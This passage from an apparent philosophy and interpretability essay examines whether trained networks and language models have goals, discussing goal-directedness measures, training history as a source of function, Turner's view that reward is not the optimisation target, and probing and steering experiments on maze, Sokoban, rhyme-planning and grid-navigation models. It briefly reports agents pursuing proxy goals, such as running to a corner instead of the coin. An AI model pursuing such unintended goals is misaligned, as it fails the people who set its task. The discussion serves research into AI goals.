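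Language models may be an exception. Their weights are fixed too, but as Goldstein and Levinstein point out, they can learn from examples and corrections in the prompt. If we tell a model that two commands have swapped effects, and it then swaps how it uses them, it has adapted in the way the test requires, without retraining.

In a 2025 paper on language models, Everitt and colleagues try to separate how goal-directed an agent is from how capable it is. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) describe the method in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. The researchers estimate an agent's capabilities in controlled settings, calculate the best behaviour those capabilities allow, and assess the agent's tendency to use them. For example, suppose one model's measured capabilities would let it complete 80% of a set of tasks, but it completes only 60%, while a weaker model could complete 30% and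 does. The weaker model completes fewer tasks but uses its capabilities more fully.

This method distinguishes inability from indifference, which MacDermott and colleagues' score can fail to do. But it starts from a goal the researchers chose, so a model that took the same steps in pursuit of something else would look just as willing to pursue the chosen goal.

### No cheese, which cheese and two mice

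Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their first example is a mouse that may be looking for cheese in a grid that contains none. No strategy is better than any other, so they say that random wandering can't be distinguished from pursuing the cheese. They acknowledge in a footnote that MacDermott and colleagues' score is zero here, as it should be for an outcome that the mouse can't affect. But the score would also be zero for any other behaviour, whether the mouse searched each square in turn or slept.

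The searching mouse may well be searching for cheese, just as people look for their keys in rooms where they didn't leave them. A goal can explain behaviour even if the agent can't achieve it. We could test the explanation by adding cheese and seeing whether the mouse stops searching. So a score of zero doesn't show that there is no goal, and MacDermott and colleagues don't claim that it does. They describe the score as a measure of the evidence that a set of variables provides. For the score to reflect the search, we have to attribute to the mouse a belief that there might be cheese, and then we are scoring a goal and a belief together.

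Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how finely we should specify a goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, or would any piece do? Does it want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it and eat it later? Experiments could answer many such questions, for example by replacing the piece of cheese or making it available only later. But we could always add another condition to the goal, and we would then need another experiment to test it.

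This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single number for how goal-directed a system is, since the results from the grid with the cliff show that the number depends on how broadly we define the goal. It is a less serious problem for particular explanations. "Amelie went to Chicago to see Carol" can be true even if nobody knows whether she would have gone to see Carol for only five minutes. Likewise, "the agent was running to the end, not to the coin" answers one question about the agent's goal, and we can accept that answer without settling the others.

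Rajcic and Søgaard's last objection is that MacDermott and colleagues' measure is for one agent in an environment that doesn't respond strategically. Suppose two mice smell the same cheese and compete to reach it, and each can see what the other does. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or it may have a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse's best move depends on which is true. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that methods from game theory can handle several agents, but that the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

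This objection counts against the calculation, but not obviously against goals. It is hard even to describe a bluff without mentioning what the bluffer wants. An observer can also often simplify the problem by fixing one mouse's behaviour, for example by replacing it with a mechanical mouse that follows a known rule, and seeing how the other responds.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. They also doubt that goals can be found inside networks, partly because of their own probing experiment. They may be right about the score, but whether an agent turns round when we move the coin doesn't depend on anyone's formal model. We do still need some hypothesis about the agent's goals to know that this is worth testing.

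### When we know the goal but not the beliefs

With CoinRun, the difficulty was that observers didn't know the agents' goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that a similar difficulty can arise even when we know the goal. They assume that an AI system tries to maximise a known quantity and that it is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where we have observed it. Even under these assumptions, we can't always predict what it will do in a new environment.

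In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B, and tries to get good outcomes for as many patients as possible. Blood pressure affects the outcome, and 40% of patients already have good blood pressure. We then deploy the AI on patients who also take a second drug that gives all of them good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that fit all the earlier observations but lead to different choices for the new patients. Their equations imply these rates of good outcomes:

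| | Earlier patients: A | Earlier patients: B | New patients: A | New patients: B | Choice for new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of beliefs | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% | B |
| Second set of beliefs | 40% | 60% | 80% | 40% | A |

They also prove exactly when observers can rule out a choice. We can rule out a treatment only if its best case is worse than another treatment's worst case. Of every 100 earlier patients, 40 had good blood pressure. Treatment A worked for 20 of these and treatment B for all 40. We have no evidence about whether either treatment would work for the other 60 if their blood pressure improved. The AI could therefore believe that A would work for 20 to 80 of every 100 new patients, and B for 40 to 100. These ranges overlap, so we can't rule out either treatment.

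An AI's goal sometimes lets us rule out a choice in a new environment. Suppose that 90 of every 100 earlier patients had good blood pressure, and that A worked for 40 of these and B for 80. Then A could work for at most 50 of every 100 new patients, while B would work for at least 80. We could be sure the AI wouldn't choose A, without knowing anything else about its beliefs or its inner workings. The theorem assumes that a goal guides the AI's choices, and shows how much we can infer from that goal when the new environment is similar enough to the old one, so it gives no reason to abandon goal explanations. But Bellot and colleagues prove a stricter limit for other beliefs. We can't tell from behaviour alone whether an AI considers its own decisions fair or harmful.

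Two medical AIs, one with each set of beliefs, could have treated every patient so far in the same way. An interpretationist can still say that they differ, because they would treat a patient on the second drug differently, and interpretationism can take account of what a system would do as well as what it has done. A causalist will say that they differ because of something inside them. Both sides can agree that the AIs' past behaviour doesn't reveal the difference. To find it, we would have to test them on such a patient or examine how each system reaches its decisions.

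## Does the training history give a network its purposes?

Two systems that have always behaved alike may have different histories. One medical AI might have learned from what happened to its patients, and another by copying a doctor's choices. Some philosophers think purposes come from this sort of history, and their first example is often an organ such as the heart.

Larry Wright gave the idea a simple form in 1973. On his analysis, X is for Z when both X is there because it does Z and Z results from X being there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and their blood circulates because they have hearts. The analysis separates what a thing is for from its other effects. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that isn't why animals have them.

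The puzzle about time has an easy answer here. An animal has a heart today because earlier hearts pumped blood and kept its ancestors alive long enough to breed. Butlin (2022) points out in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that such an explanation refers to the effects of earlier things of the same type. Those effects are in the past, so they can be causes in the ordinary way.

But Wright's analysis counts too many things as functions. In a counterexample by Christopher Boorse, a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The leak is there because it poisons people, but nobody would say it is *for* poisoning them. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoid such cases by defining a part's function as whatever its predecessors did that made natural selection favour them. The leak has no such predecessors, so it has no function. Since function depends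 on the past, a heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, which is why we can call it defective.

### What the history explains

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske distinguished triggering causes, which make something happen now, from structuring causes, which set up the system so that a trigger has the effect it does. Pressing a doorbell is the triggering cause of the ring. The electrician's wiring is the structuring cause, because it explains why the button rings a bell instead of opening the garage.

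When a network produces an output, the trigger is its input, and training did the wiring. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, give a standard rule for one step of training by gradient descent:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the weights, t counts the steps, and L is the loss, a measure of error. The gradient ∇L lists how quickly the loss would rise if we increased each weight slightly, and η sets the size of the step. Each weight therefore moves a little in whichever direction lowers the loss.

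Training by reward can use a similar rule. Suppose a tiny network chooses between left and right at random, with odds that depend on its scores for the two moves. Unit A is active only when the gap in the wall is on the left, and unit B switches on and off for no reason. Both start with a weight of zero on the score for "left". After each rewarded move, the training program adjusts the weights to make that move more likely in the same situation. These are the adjustments after four rewarded moves, if we calculate them all from the starting weights and set η to 1:

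| Gap | Unit A | Unit B | Rewarded move | Change in A's weight | Change in B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 1 | Left | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Left | 1 | 0 | Left | +0.5 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | Right | 0 | −0.5 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | Right | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | +1.0 | 0 |

When the gap is on the left, the agent now steps left 73% of the time instead of 50%. Unit A gained this influence because it had been active when stepping left led to reward. Unit B was active just as often, but its changes cancelled out.

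Dretske thought this kind of history could turn a mere signal into a reason. As Butlin describes Dretske's theory, a system acts when one of its internal states correlates with some feature of the world and the system learns, partly because of that correlation, to produce an output when it is in that state. For example, a bird learns to peck at red pellets because a state of its visual system occurs when they are in view and they turn out to be good to eat.

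Someone who knows only the final weights can tell that unit A adds 1.0 to the score for "left" and unit B adds nothing, but needs the training history to explain why. Researchers can know this history much better than biologists know the history of hearts because, as Simon and colleagues note, they can record every weight, activation and gradient during training.

Gradient descent may not really be selection, since mutations are random, whereas training adjusts weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference doesn't matter, because both processes optimise something and so let us distinguish normal from abnormal performance. They may be right, but Wright's wording fits gradient descent less well. Natural selection keeps what has already worked, while gradient descent changes a weight because of what the change *would* do. Still, if a change raises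 the loss, later steps will tend to reverse it, so the weights that remain are there partly because of their effects.

Some weights get no purpose from training. If a unit was inactive throughout training, its outgoing weights never changed under this rule and still have their random starting values. If the unit then switches on in an unfamiliar layout and pushes the agent left, the history of selection gives that push no purpose.

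### Functions and goals

A heart has a function but no goals, so we need to know what kind of history could also give a system goals. Butlin argues that Dretske's conditions aren't enough for a system to have goals. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets them. It learned to output "panda" when in certain internal states because those states correlated with pictures of pandas. Yet labelling pandas seems to be a function of AlexNet, not one of its goals.

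AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the training program supplies the correct output for each input and the network's outputs do not affect later inputs. In reinforcement learning, each output affects what the system faces next, and the system may have to give up immediate reward for later reward. Butlin proposes that a system is an agent only if it learned to produce its outputs by a process that is sensitive to their instrumental value, meaning their value in bringing about later reward.

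His main example is Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward for each move in each situation. After every move, the program adjusts the estimate in the direction of an error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, Q(s, a) is the estimate for the move just made, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best move in the new situation. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

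Suppose we train the grid agent this way, with γ at 0.9 and a reward of 1 for reaching the marked square. All the estimates start at zero. When the agent first reaches the square, only the estimate for its last step rises. The next time it takes that route, the estimate for the step before rises too, because that step led to a situation with a good estimate. With repetition, the increases spread back to the step left towards the gap, which starts a seven-step route to the square. Its estimate settles at 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. Stepping right brings the agent nearer to the square in a straight line, but it would then have to come back, making the route nine steps long. The estimate for "right" is therefore only 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, and the agent learns to step left because of where that step leads.

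Suppose we train a second network by supervised learning to copy the first one's moves. It steps left in the same places, but on Butlin's view it is not an agent. The gap and the square affected its training only through the moves it copied, and that training took no account of where the moves led. This is uncomfortable if the two networks work alike inside, because every experiment on them would come out the same. Butlin accepts that agency depends on history and not just on present dispositions. His account concerns the standards by which a system's outputs count as successes or failures, and he says it is not meant to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or how goal-directed behaviour in animals differs from habit.

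By the same reasoning, Butlin denies that a language model trained only to predict text is an agent. When the model is used, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, but during training its predictions did not affect the text that followed. Developers of many current models follow this training with the kind of reinforcement learning that *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) examines. In this second stage, the early words of a response affect the later ones, and the reward can depend on all of them, so the stage seems to meet Butlin's condition.

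Reinforcement learning may account for only a few of the words a language model produces. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that it mainly changes the output at a small number of critical positions, often at words such as "But" or "Wait" where the reasoning turns, and leaves the model's output distribution largely intact. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that accuracy rose when a few words in a base model's responses were replaced with those that the model trained by reinforcement learning would have chosen. Adding "Wait" more often by fixed rules didn't produce the same benefit, so the placement of these words matters.

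If Butlin is right that an output is an action only when the right kind of learning explains it, a single response could contain a few actions among many words that are mere predictions. We can't count the actions just by finding the words that reinforcement learning changed, because it may also have strengthened a word that the base model would have chosen anyway, much as Amelie might have had a second sufficient reason to go to Chicago.

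### Predicting errors from the training task

If training structures a network, we should be able to learn about the network from the task it was trained on. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) calls this the teleological approach and compares it with a method in biology. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds a year and have to find them again. Scrub jays rely less on stored food, so we would expect nutcrackers to have better spatial memories, and experiments show that they do.

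Since language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of internet text, McCoy and colleagues reasoned that they should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. By Bayes' rule, choosing the most probable output for an input means choosing the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

Suppose a coded message says that some names "were chanted". A perfect decoder would give every other reading a likelihood of zero, so the prior probability of the answer, P(output), couldn't affect the result. But an imperfect decoder might give "chanted" a likelihood of 0.6 and "changed" a likelihood of 0.1. If "changed" is 20 times as probable beforehand, the decoder will choose it, because 0.1 × 20 is more than 0.6. These numbers are invented, but GPT-4 did decode "chanted" as "changed".

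To test the prediction, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, gave five models eleven simple tasks. They made unlikely answers by replacing words in ordinary sentences and then shuffling the result. These were some of GPT-4's scores:

| Task | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a message by shifting each letter 13 places | 51% | 13% |
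| Put a reversed list of words in order | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

The models also did better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages for each of the three most common letter shifts online, but less than 3% for any other shift.

Those models are now old. In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an early model that OpenAI trained to reason before answering. It performed much better but showed the same pattern. Its accuracy on the 13-letter shift still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), but it used far more words of hidden reasoning for the second letters.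 McCoy and colleagues conclude that we have to consider every kind of training a system has had, not only the first.

These scores may not hold for later reasoning models. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes conflicting evidence from late 2025 and 2026 about how reliably such models reason. The method doesn't depend on the old scores, but it is an open question how much next-word prediction still shapes the newest models.

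The experiments support a historical explanation that made risky predictions. They don't show that GPT-4 wrote "changed" *in order to* produce likely text. McCoy and colleagues say explicitly that they aren't claiming the models calculate a likelihood and a prior. They also expect any system that learns statistically to do better on common tasks, so part of the evidence is about statistical learning in general rather than next-word prediction. A more direct test would change only the training history, for example by training a model on text in which a shift of 12 is as common as a shift of 13.

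### Reward and what the network seeks

In his 2022 essay "Reward Is Not the Optimization Target", Alex Turner argues that a trained system does not necessarily try to achieve what it was trained to achieve. He points out that in reinforcement learning, reward is a number that determines how strongly the training program reinforces the computations that came before it. The trained system need not seek reward or even detect it.

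Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, its network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens the computations that deal with them. The robot may later learn that pressing the button delivers reward. But it will press the button itself only if something in its network already favours plans that lead to reward, and the training so far may not have built this.

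Our small table works the same way. The reward determined which changes the program made, but neither unit carries any information about reward. Shah and colleagues' agent, which kept following the wrong bot while its reward fell, seems to be a real example. But Turner's argument doesn't rule out a network coming to pursue reward. If some unit had predicted reward and steered the moves that earned it, training could have strengthened that unit too. We would have to examine the network to know which happened.

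Butlin says that the outputs of a reinforcement learner are for greater reward, by a standard that the system's history sets. Turner attacks a similar-sounding view about what drives the system now. The two can differ in animals too. A taste for sweet and fatty foods helped our ancestors when such foods were scarce, but someone who reaches for a doughnut usually wants the doughnut, not a reserve of calories. Likewise, the agent that ran past the coin had learned to run right because running right used to end at the coin. That explains the habit, but it doesn't show that the agent was still trying to get the coin.

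### The same weights with another history

Somebody could fill in a network's weights by tossing coins and, by chance, get exactly the weights of our trained grid agent. For a network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each, the odds against this have more than 4,800 digits, but it is possible. The accidental network would step left wherever the trained one does, and it would respond as the trained one does if we set any of its units to zero or copied in activations from another run. But nothing selected its weights for anything, so on a historical account it has no functions or goals.

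Philosophers know the human version of this case as swampman, a perfect replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp. Butlin accepts that swampman would not be an agent at first. Many people find this hard to believe, and the network case shows why. Training affects a step only through the weights, so with the weights fixed, the history makes no further difference to what the network does. An explanation that is true of one network but false of its exact duplicate therefore can't describe what produces the step at the time.

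Defenders of the historical view can reply that they are explaining why the agent has a mechanism that turns this layout into "left", not why it took the step. The trained agent has the mechanism because stepping towards gaps used to lead to reward, whereas the accidental one has it because the coins happened to fall that way. These explanations differ, as they should. Dretske would add that behaviour is the whole process in which an internal state causes a movement, not just the movement, so whatever explains the process does explain behaviour. This preserves a sense in which the trained network acts for reasons, but only by changing the question from why the agent stepped left to why it has a mechanism that makes it do so.

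We can make a duplicate without relying on luck by training two grid agents from the same random starting weights, on the same layouts and with the same random draws. One training program rewards the agent for reaching the marked square, and the other for reaching the top right corner. Because the mark is always in that corner, both programs give the same rewards at the same moments and make the same adjustments, so the two networks end up with identical weights.

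If we go by what each program checked for, the first network's purpose is to reach the mark and the second's is to reach the corner. Suppose we then move the mark and both agents run to the corner. The first has failed at what it was trained to do and the second has succeeded. That difference matters, at least to the people who wanted the mark found, but the same thing caused both agents to run to the corner.

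So a training history can support the claims that a unit is there to detect gaps, that an agent has a habit because the habit used to lead to the mark, and that a network has malfunctioned. It can't show whether either agent ran to the corner in order to reach it, because the answer has to be the same for both.

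## Have goals been found inside networks, and does changing them change behaviour?

Networks with different training histories can work in exactly the same way, so researchers who want to know what goal a network has must examine the network itself. They often begin with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some information from the network's activations. If the probe is usually right about new inputs, the activations carry that information.

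A probe can find information in a network's activations that the network doesn't use. We earlier imagined a unit in the grid agent that registered the way to the corner but had outgoing weights of zero. A probe could read the direction of the corner from that unit perfectly, although the unit had no effect on any move. To find out whether the network uses the information, we have to change the activations and see whether its behaviour changes.

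Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, relates this distinction to theories of what an internal state represents. In some theories, this depends on what the state correlates with, and in others, on how it affects later processing and behaviour. He describes a network that learned to play the board game Othello. Researchers trained probes to identify which squares held black or white tiles from the network's activations. When they changed the pattern for "black tile on e4" to the one for "white tile on e4", the network's moves became more suitable for a board with a white tile there.

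So that network used its record of the board. But such a record is more like a belief than a goal, and many experiments reported as finding goals raise the same problem.

### Moving the cheese without moving it

Langosco and colleagues' maze-running mouse is a natural place to look for a goal inside a network, because it often seemed to pursue the wrong one. They trained fifteen versions of the network, each with the cheese in a different-sized region at the top right of the maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the version trained with the cheese always somewhere in the top right five-by-five squares, a network with 3.5 million weights.

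The researchers first studied the network's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner forked. The network reached the cheese in 71% of them, so it did not simply ignore cheese outside the corner. Using three distances in the maze, the researchers could predict with 82% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. The network was more likely to go to cheese that was close to the fork in a straight line, even after they accounted for the length of the path.

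Mini and colleagues then examined a layer about halfway through the network. Its 32,768 activations form 128 grids, or channels, each of which is roughly a map of the maze. In 11 channels, the high activations followed the cheese when the researchers moved it. To test whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced the activations in them with those from another maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when it had the cheese in the same place. The channels therefore affect the route largely through the position of the cheese, though the 11% suggests that they also carry other information. We shouldn't expect the first figure to be 100%, because two positions of the cheese can require the same move and the network sometimes ignores the cheese.

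When the researchers set a single activation in one of the channels to a high value, the network often headed for the matching part of the maze instead of the real cheese. They couldn't send it everywhere, and it was harder to steer to places far from its usual path to the corner. They also removed the cheese and measured how likely the network was to take each step of the direct route to a target. The average was 0.65 when they edited one channel and 0.70 when they edited all eleven. Real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must respond to cheese too.

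Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representations of a goal, but redirecting the network in this way doesn't show that the channels carry more than a location. The same was true of the units that registered the mark in our grid.

Mini and colleagues also recorded the network's activations in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it, and called the difference the "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector from the network's activations, the network became much less likely to head for the cheese. If the vector were something like an appetite, subtracting it should have this effect wherever the cheese is, whereas if it represented cheese in a particular square, subtracting it should affect only the response to cheese in that square. They report that subtracting the vector often has the same effect as stopping the network from perceiving cheese at a particular location,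 which favours the second reading. Adding the vector did not make the network more likely to head for the cheese, although it might have done so if the vector controlled an appetite.

The researchers made a similar vector for the corner by comparing a maze with a copy whose top right point was higher up. Adding this vector made the network more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the network less likely to go there. The corner vector may be closer to a goal than the cheese vector is, since the network tends to seek the corner even without cheese there. But the corner vector comes from a change in the maze's shape, so it too could be information about where something is.

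### Plans for pushing boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked targets and can easily ruin a level by getting a box permanently stuck. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban with four boxes on an eight-by-eight board. The agent is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no separate component for predicting the results of its moves. Taufeeque and colleagues had shown that agents of this design play better with extra computing time before they act. Planning would explain this improvement, but complicated rules of thumb might too.

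Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if these ever happen. Both depend on the agent's future moves, so the researchers could only work them out after watching it finish the level.

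The probes were very simple. For each square they read 32 activations and chose among five answers (four directions and "never"), which takes 160 weights. They did far better than similar probes that read the board itself, so the agent must already have computed much of what was needed to predict its own moves. Adding the activations for the eight neighbouring squares made little difference, so the agent seems to store its prediction for each square in that square's activations.

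When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing. The paths changed while the agent was computing. In one example, the agent began forming a promising route, dropped it when it turned out to be blocked, and formed a longer one. In other examples, it extended a path forwards from a box or backwards from a target, often working on several paths at once.

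These examples are only descriptive, but Bush and colleagues also changed the activations that carried the arrows. This let them steer the agent into forming and carrying out plans they had chosen. So the agent's plans influence its moves, as their definition requires. During training, the plans appeared at the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computing time.

Finding plans tells us more about what the agent is after than the maze experiments do, though a plan is a means to a goal and not the goal itself. The agent sometimes changes which target it plans to push a box to, but the new plan still ends with the box on a target. When it builds a path backwards from a target, it treats the target as the place where the path has to end. This resembles William James's description of Romeo, who keeps the same end while varying his means.

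But this agent has only ever had to solve one kind of puzzle. Its whole planning process could be built around getting boxes onto targets, so it may have no state that specifies this as the goal. To look for such a state, we would need a Sokoban version of our agent with the lamp, one that had also learned to push boxes into corners when given a signal.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Language models also prepare for what they will write later. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues found that a Claude model writing rhyming couplets selected a rhyming word before it wrote the words leading up to it. Friedman and Duede explain the method in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026). The researchers replaced parts of the model with simpler components trained to give the same outputs with far fewer active units. They could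 then trace how features, which are parts of the model that people can often interpret, affect one another and the final choice of word.

The philosopher Iwan Williams has asked whether features like these are intentions. On the theory he uses, an intention has the function of bringing about what it represents, can concern the future, and can be abstract enough that several outcomes would satisfy it. It also involves commitment and fits into a wider set of plans. Friedman and Duede report that Williams thinks the features plausibly meet the first three conditions. For example, a feature can concern a word at least ten tokens ahead.

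He is less sure about commitment, because a rhyme the model doesn't choose can still affect the line. For example, a model that has settled on "hat" may write a line that would also suit "cat". Friedman and Duede reply that people, too, often carry out a plan they have decided on in a way that leaves a good alternative open.

If "cat" is a backup plan, the model should switch to it when something rules out "hat" halfway through the line. If the influence of "cat" is only a leftover from the choice between the two words, we have no particular reason to expect that switch. In either case, the chosen word is like the target in a Sokoban plan. Identifying it shows which word the line is heading towards, but not whether any state in the network makes the model look for a rhyme.

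### A language model on a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt to combine these methods for a language model. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights, on grids much like ours. The model received the whole grid as text, with one letter marking its own position and another marking the goal, and wrote some reasoning before choosing each step. Its instructions were to reach the goal in as few steps as possible.

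The researchers tested the model on grids from 7×7 to 15×15, with layouts ranging from no inner walls to a dense maze. The model chose a best move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. The researchers then reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, swapped the start with the goal, or exchanged rows and columns. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. Because the researchers changed the input directly, this is causal evidence about how the input affects behaviour. It counts against explanations such as "the model tends to go right", which predict worse performance on rotated grids. But the changes may have had effects that the researchers didn't detect, and any competent method of finding routes would pass the same test.

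In another experiment, the researchers put a key in the grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the instructions.

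It's hard to tell how much of the 17% is due to attraction to the key without knowing how often the model crosses the same square when there is no key on it. The instructions for these grids also included the rule that the model must pick up a key before it can open a door, so it may have been following that rule where it didn't apply.

A third kind of grid had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. This time the researchers also ran the same grids without the key, and the model succeeded in 76% of runs, compared with 71% when the key was there. They don't report how often it took the same route without the key, so we can't tell how much of its preference for that route was due to the key.

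To find out what the model's activations encoded about the grid, the researchers trained probes on activations from just before the model started its written reasoning. A nonlinear probe identified what was in each square with up to 76% accuracy, while a linear probe reached 39% on the same grids. The resulting maps often marked several squares near the goal as the goal, but the most likely square was on average less than two steps from the true goal, even on the largest grids.

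Since an agent can miss its goal because of mistaken beliefs, the researchers then asked whether the model's mistakes made sense given its map. These are some of their results:

| Grid | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Mistaken moves that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 11×11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
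| 15×15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

Across all sizes, about 58% of the mistakes were sensible moves according to the decoded map, which fits the idea that the model was heading for the goal with a poor sense of where things were. But a wrong move can fit a wrong map by chance, since there are only four moves and often more than one is best. To rule this out, we would need to know how often the mistakes fit a map from another grid. The real grid also predicted the model's moves at least as well as the decoded map did in all three rows. We would expect the decoded map to predict them better if it accurately recorded the model's beliefs and the model acted on those beliefs. The researchers suggest that reducing the blurry map to a single goal square makes it less accurate than the model's own information.

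They also trained a decoder to read the next ten moves from the activations all at once, so that it couldn't use its guess about one move to help with the next. After the model's written reasoning, the decoder got the first move right 66% of the time, compared with 42% before the reasoning. For the first five moves together, it did better with the activations from before the reasoning, getting all five right 7% of the time. Random guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time, but a decoder that had learned only that agents often take several steps in the same direction would also beat that. The decoded plans, like the maps, are correlational evidence.

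Attempts to turn this into causal evidence mostly failed. The researchers took pairs of grids in which the agent or the goal was in different places and no move was best in both. They copied activations from one run into the other, a form of interchange intervention. Copying the activations of a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once did change it, but only when they copied the activations for the text of the grid or for the last token before the answer.

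The zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the information in the map, because other layers still held the original information. As with the grid agent's two signals, removing one source may change nothing if another is enough. We also learn little from the successful swaps. Copying every layer over the whole text of the grid is almost the same as giving the model the other grid as input, and copying every layer at the last token may just copy a decision the model has already made. So the experiment shows that the move depends on the activations, which we already knew, but not that it depends on a map, a plan or a goal.

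These swaps also change only where the agent or the goal square is, not whether the model is trying to reach the square. A test like the one with the lamp would copy activations between two runs on the same grid, one where the model is told to reach the square and one where it is told to keep away from it.

### A thousand small networks

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes can find goals in networks. To support this, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks with artificial data. They then trained a second classifier to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Both linear and nonlinear versions of this classifier did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because so many different settings of the weights can realise the same goal.

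Weights can differ greatly between networks that do the same thing. Suppose a network with one unit between its input and output multiplies the input by one weight and the result by another. With weights of 2 and 3, it multiplies the input by 6, as it does with weights of 1 and 6 or −2 and −3. In a larger network, we can also rearrange the units in a layer without changing any output, and ten units have more than 3.6 million possible orders. A classifier that sees only long lists of weights may find no pattern in them.

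But the weights do contain the information. If the tasks require different answers, we can tell which one a network has learned by running it on a few examples of each, and its answers depend only on its weights and those examples. So the result shows only that a particular kind of classifier can't extract the information from raw weights. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their classifiers' limitations might explain the result, although they think the cause is deeper.

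The experiment didn't test activations, so it is even weaker evidence about them. Mini and colleagues and Bush and colleagues each studied a single network, whose units kept the same roles from one input to the next, so they didn't have to match units between networks. The experiment is better evidence against a universal goal detector, trained on some networks and then used on others. It is also doubtful that sorting data into two classes is a goal. On Butlin's view, it would be a function of these networks, as labelling pandas is a function of AlexNet.

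Rajcic and Søgaard make a stronger argument from biology. They cite a study by El-Gaby and colleagues (2024) in which mice learned the structure of a task, and nerve cells tracked how far a mouse had progressed towards a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that the mice could be guided to several possible destinations by registering only their progress, without representing the goal itself.

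A network could work like this too. Suppose our grid agent had a unit that registered when the agent was halfway to the goal, and other units that chose the next step based on how far it had come. Changing the first unit would change the agent's behaviour, and a probe could read the agent's progress from it, but no unit would encode the goal's location. GPT-OSS-20B may have something similar, since Arghal and colleagues could also read the distance to the goal from its activations, with an average error of about three steps.

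If the same progress signal serves several destinations, however, something else must determine which one the agent is progressing towards. In a mouse or a network that can do several tasks, that might be another internal state, which would be a better candidate for the goal than the progress signal. Or it might be the surroundings, if a given series of steps can lead to only one place. Rajcic and Søgaard stress this second possibility. They suggest that a mouse might search for cheese while registering only that it is looking for something yellow. It would then be a mistake to search the mouse's brain for a representation of cheese, although "it is looking for cheese" could still be true.

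### A log of beliefs and goals

Chalmers is more hopeful. He wants researchers to explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, meaning attitudes such as belief and desire towards something that could be true or false. Finding which concepts are active in a network isn't enough for this, because if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". And if a network represents a war, it matters a great deal whether it believes the war has started or has the war as a goal.

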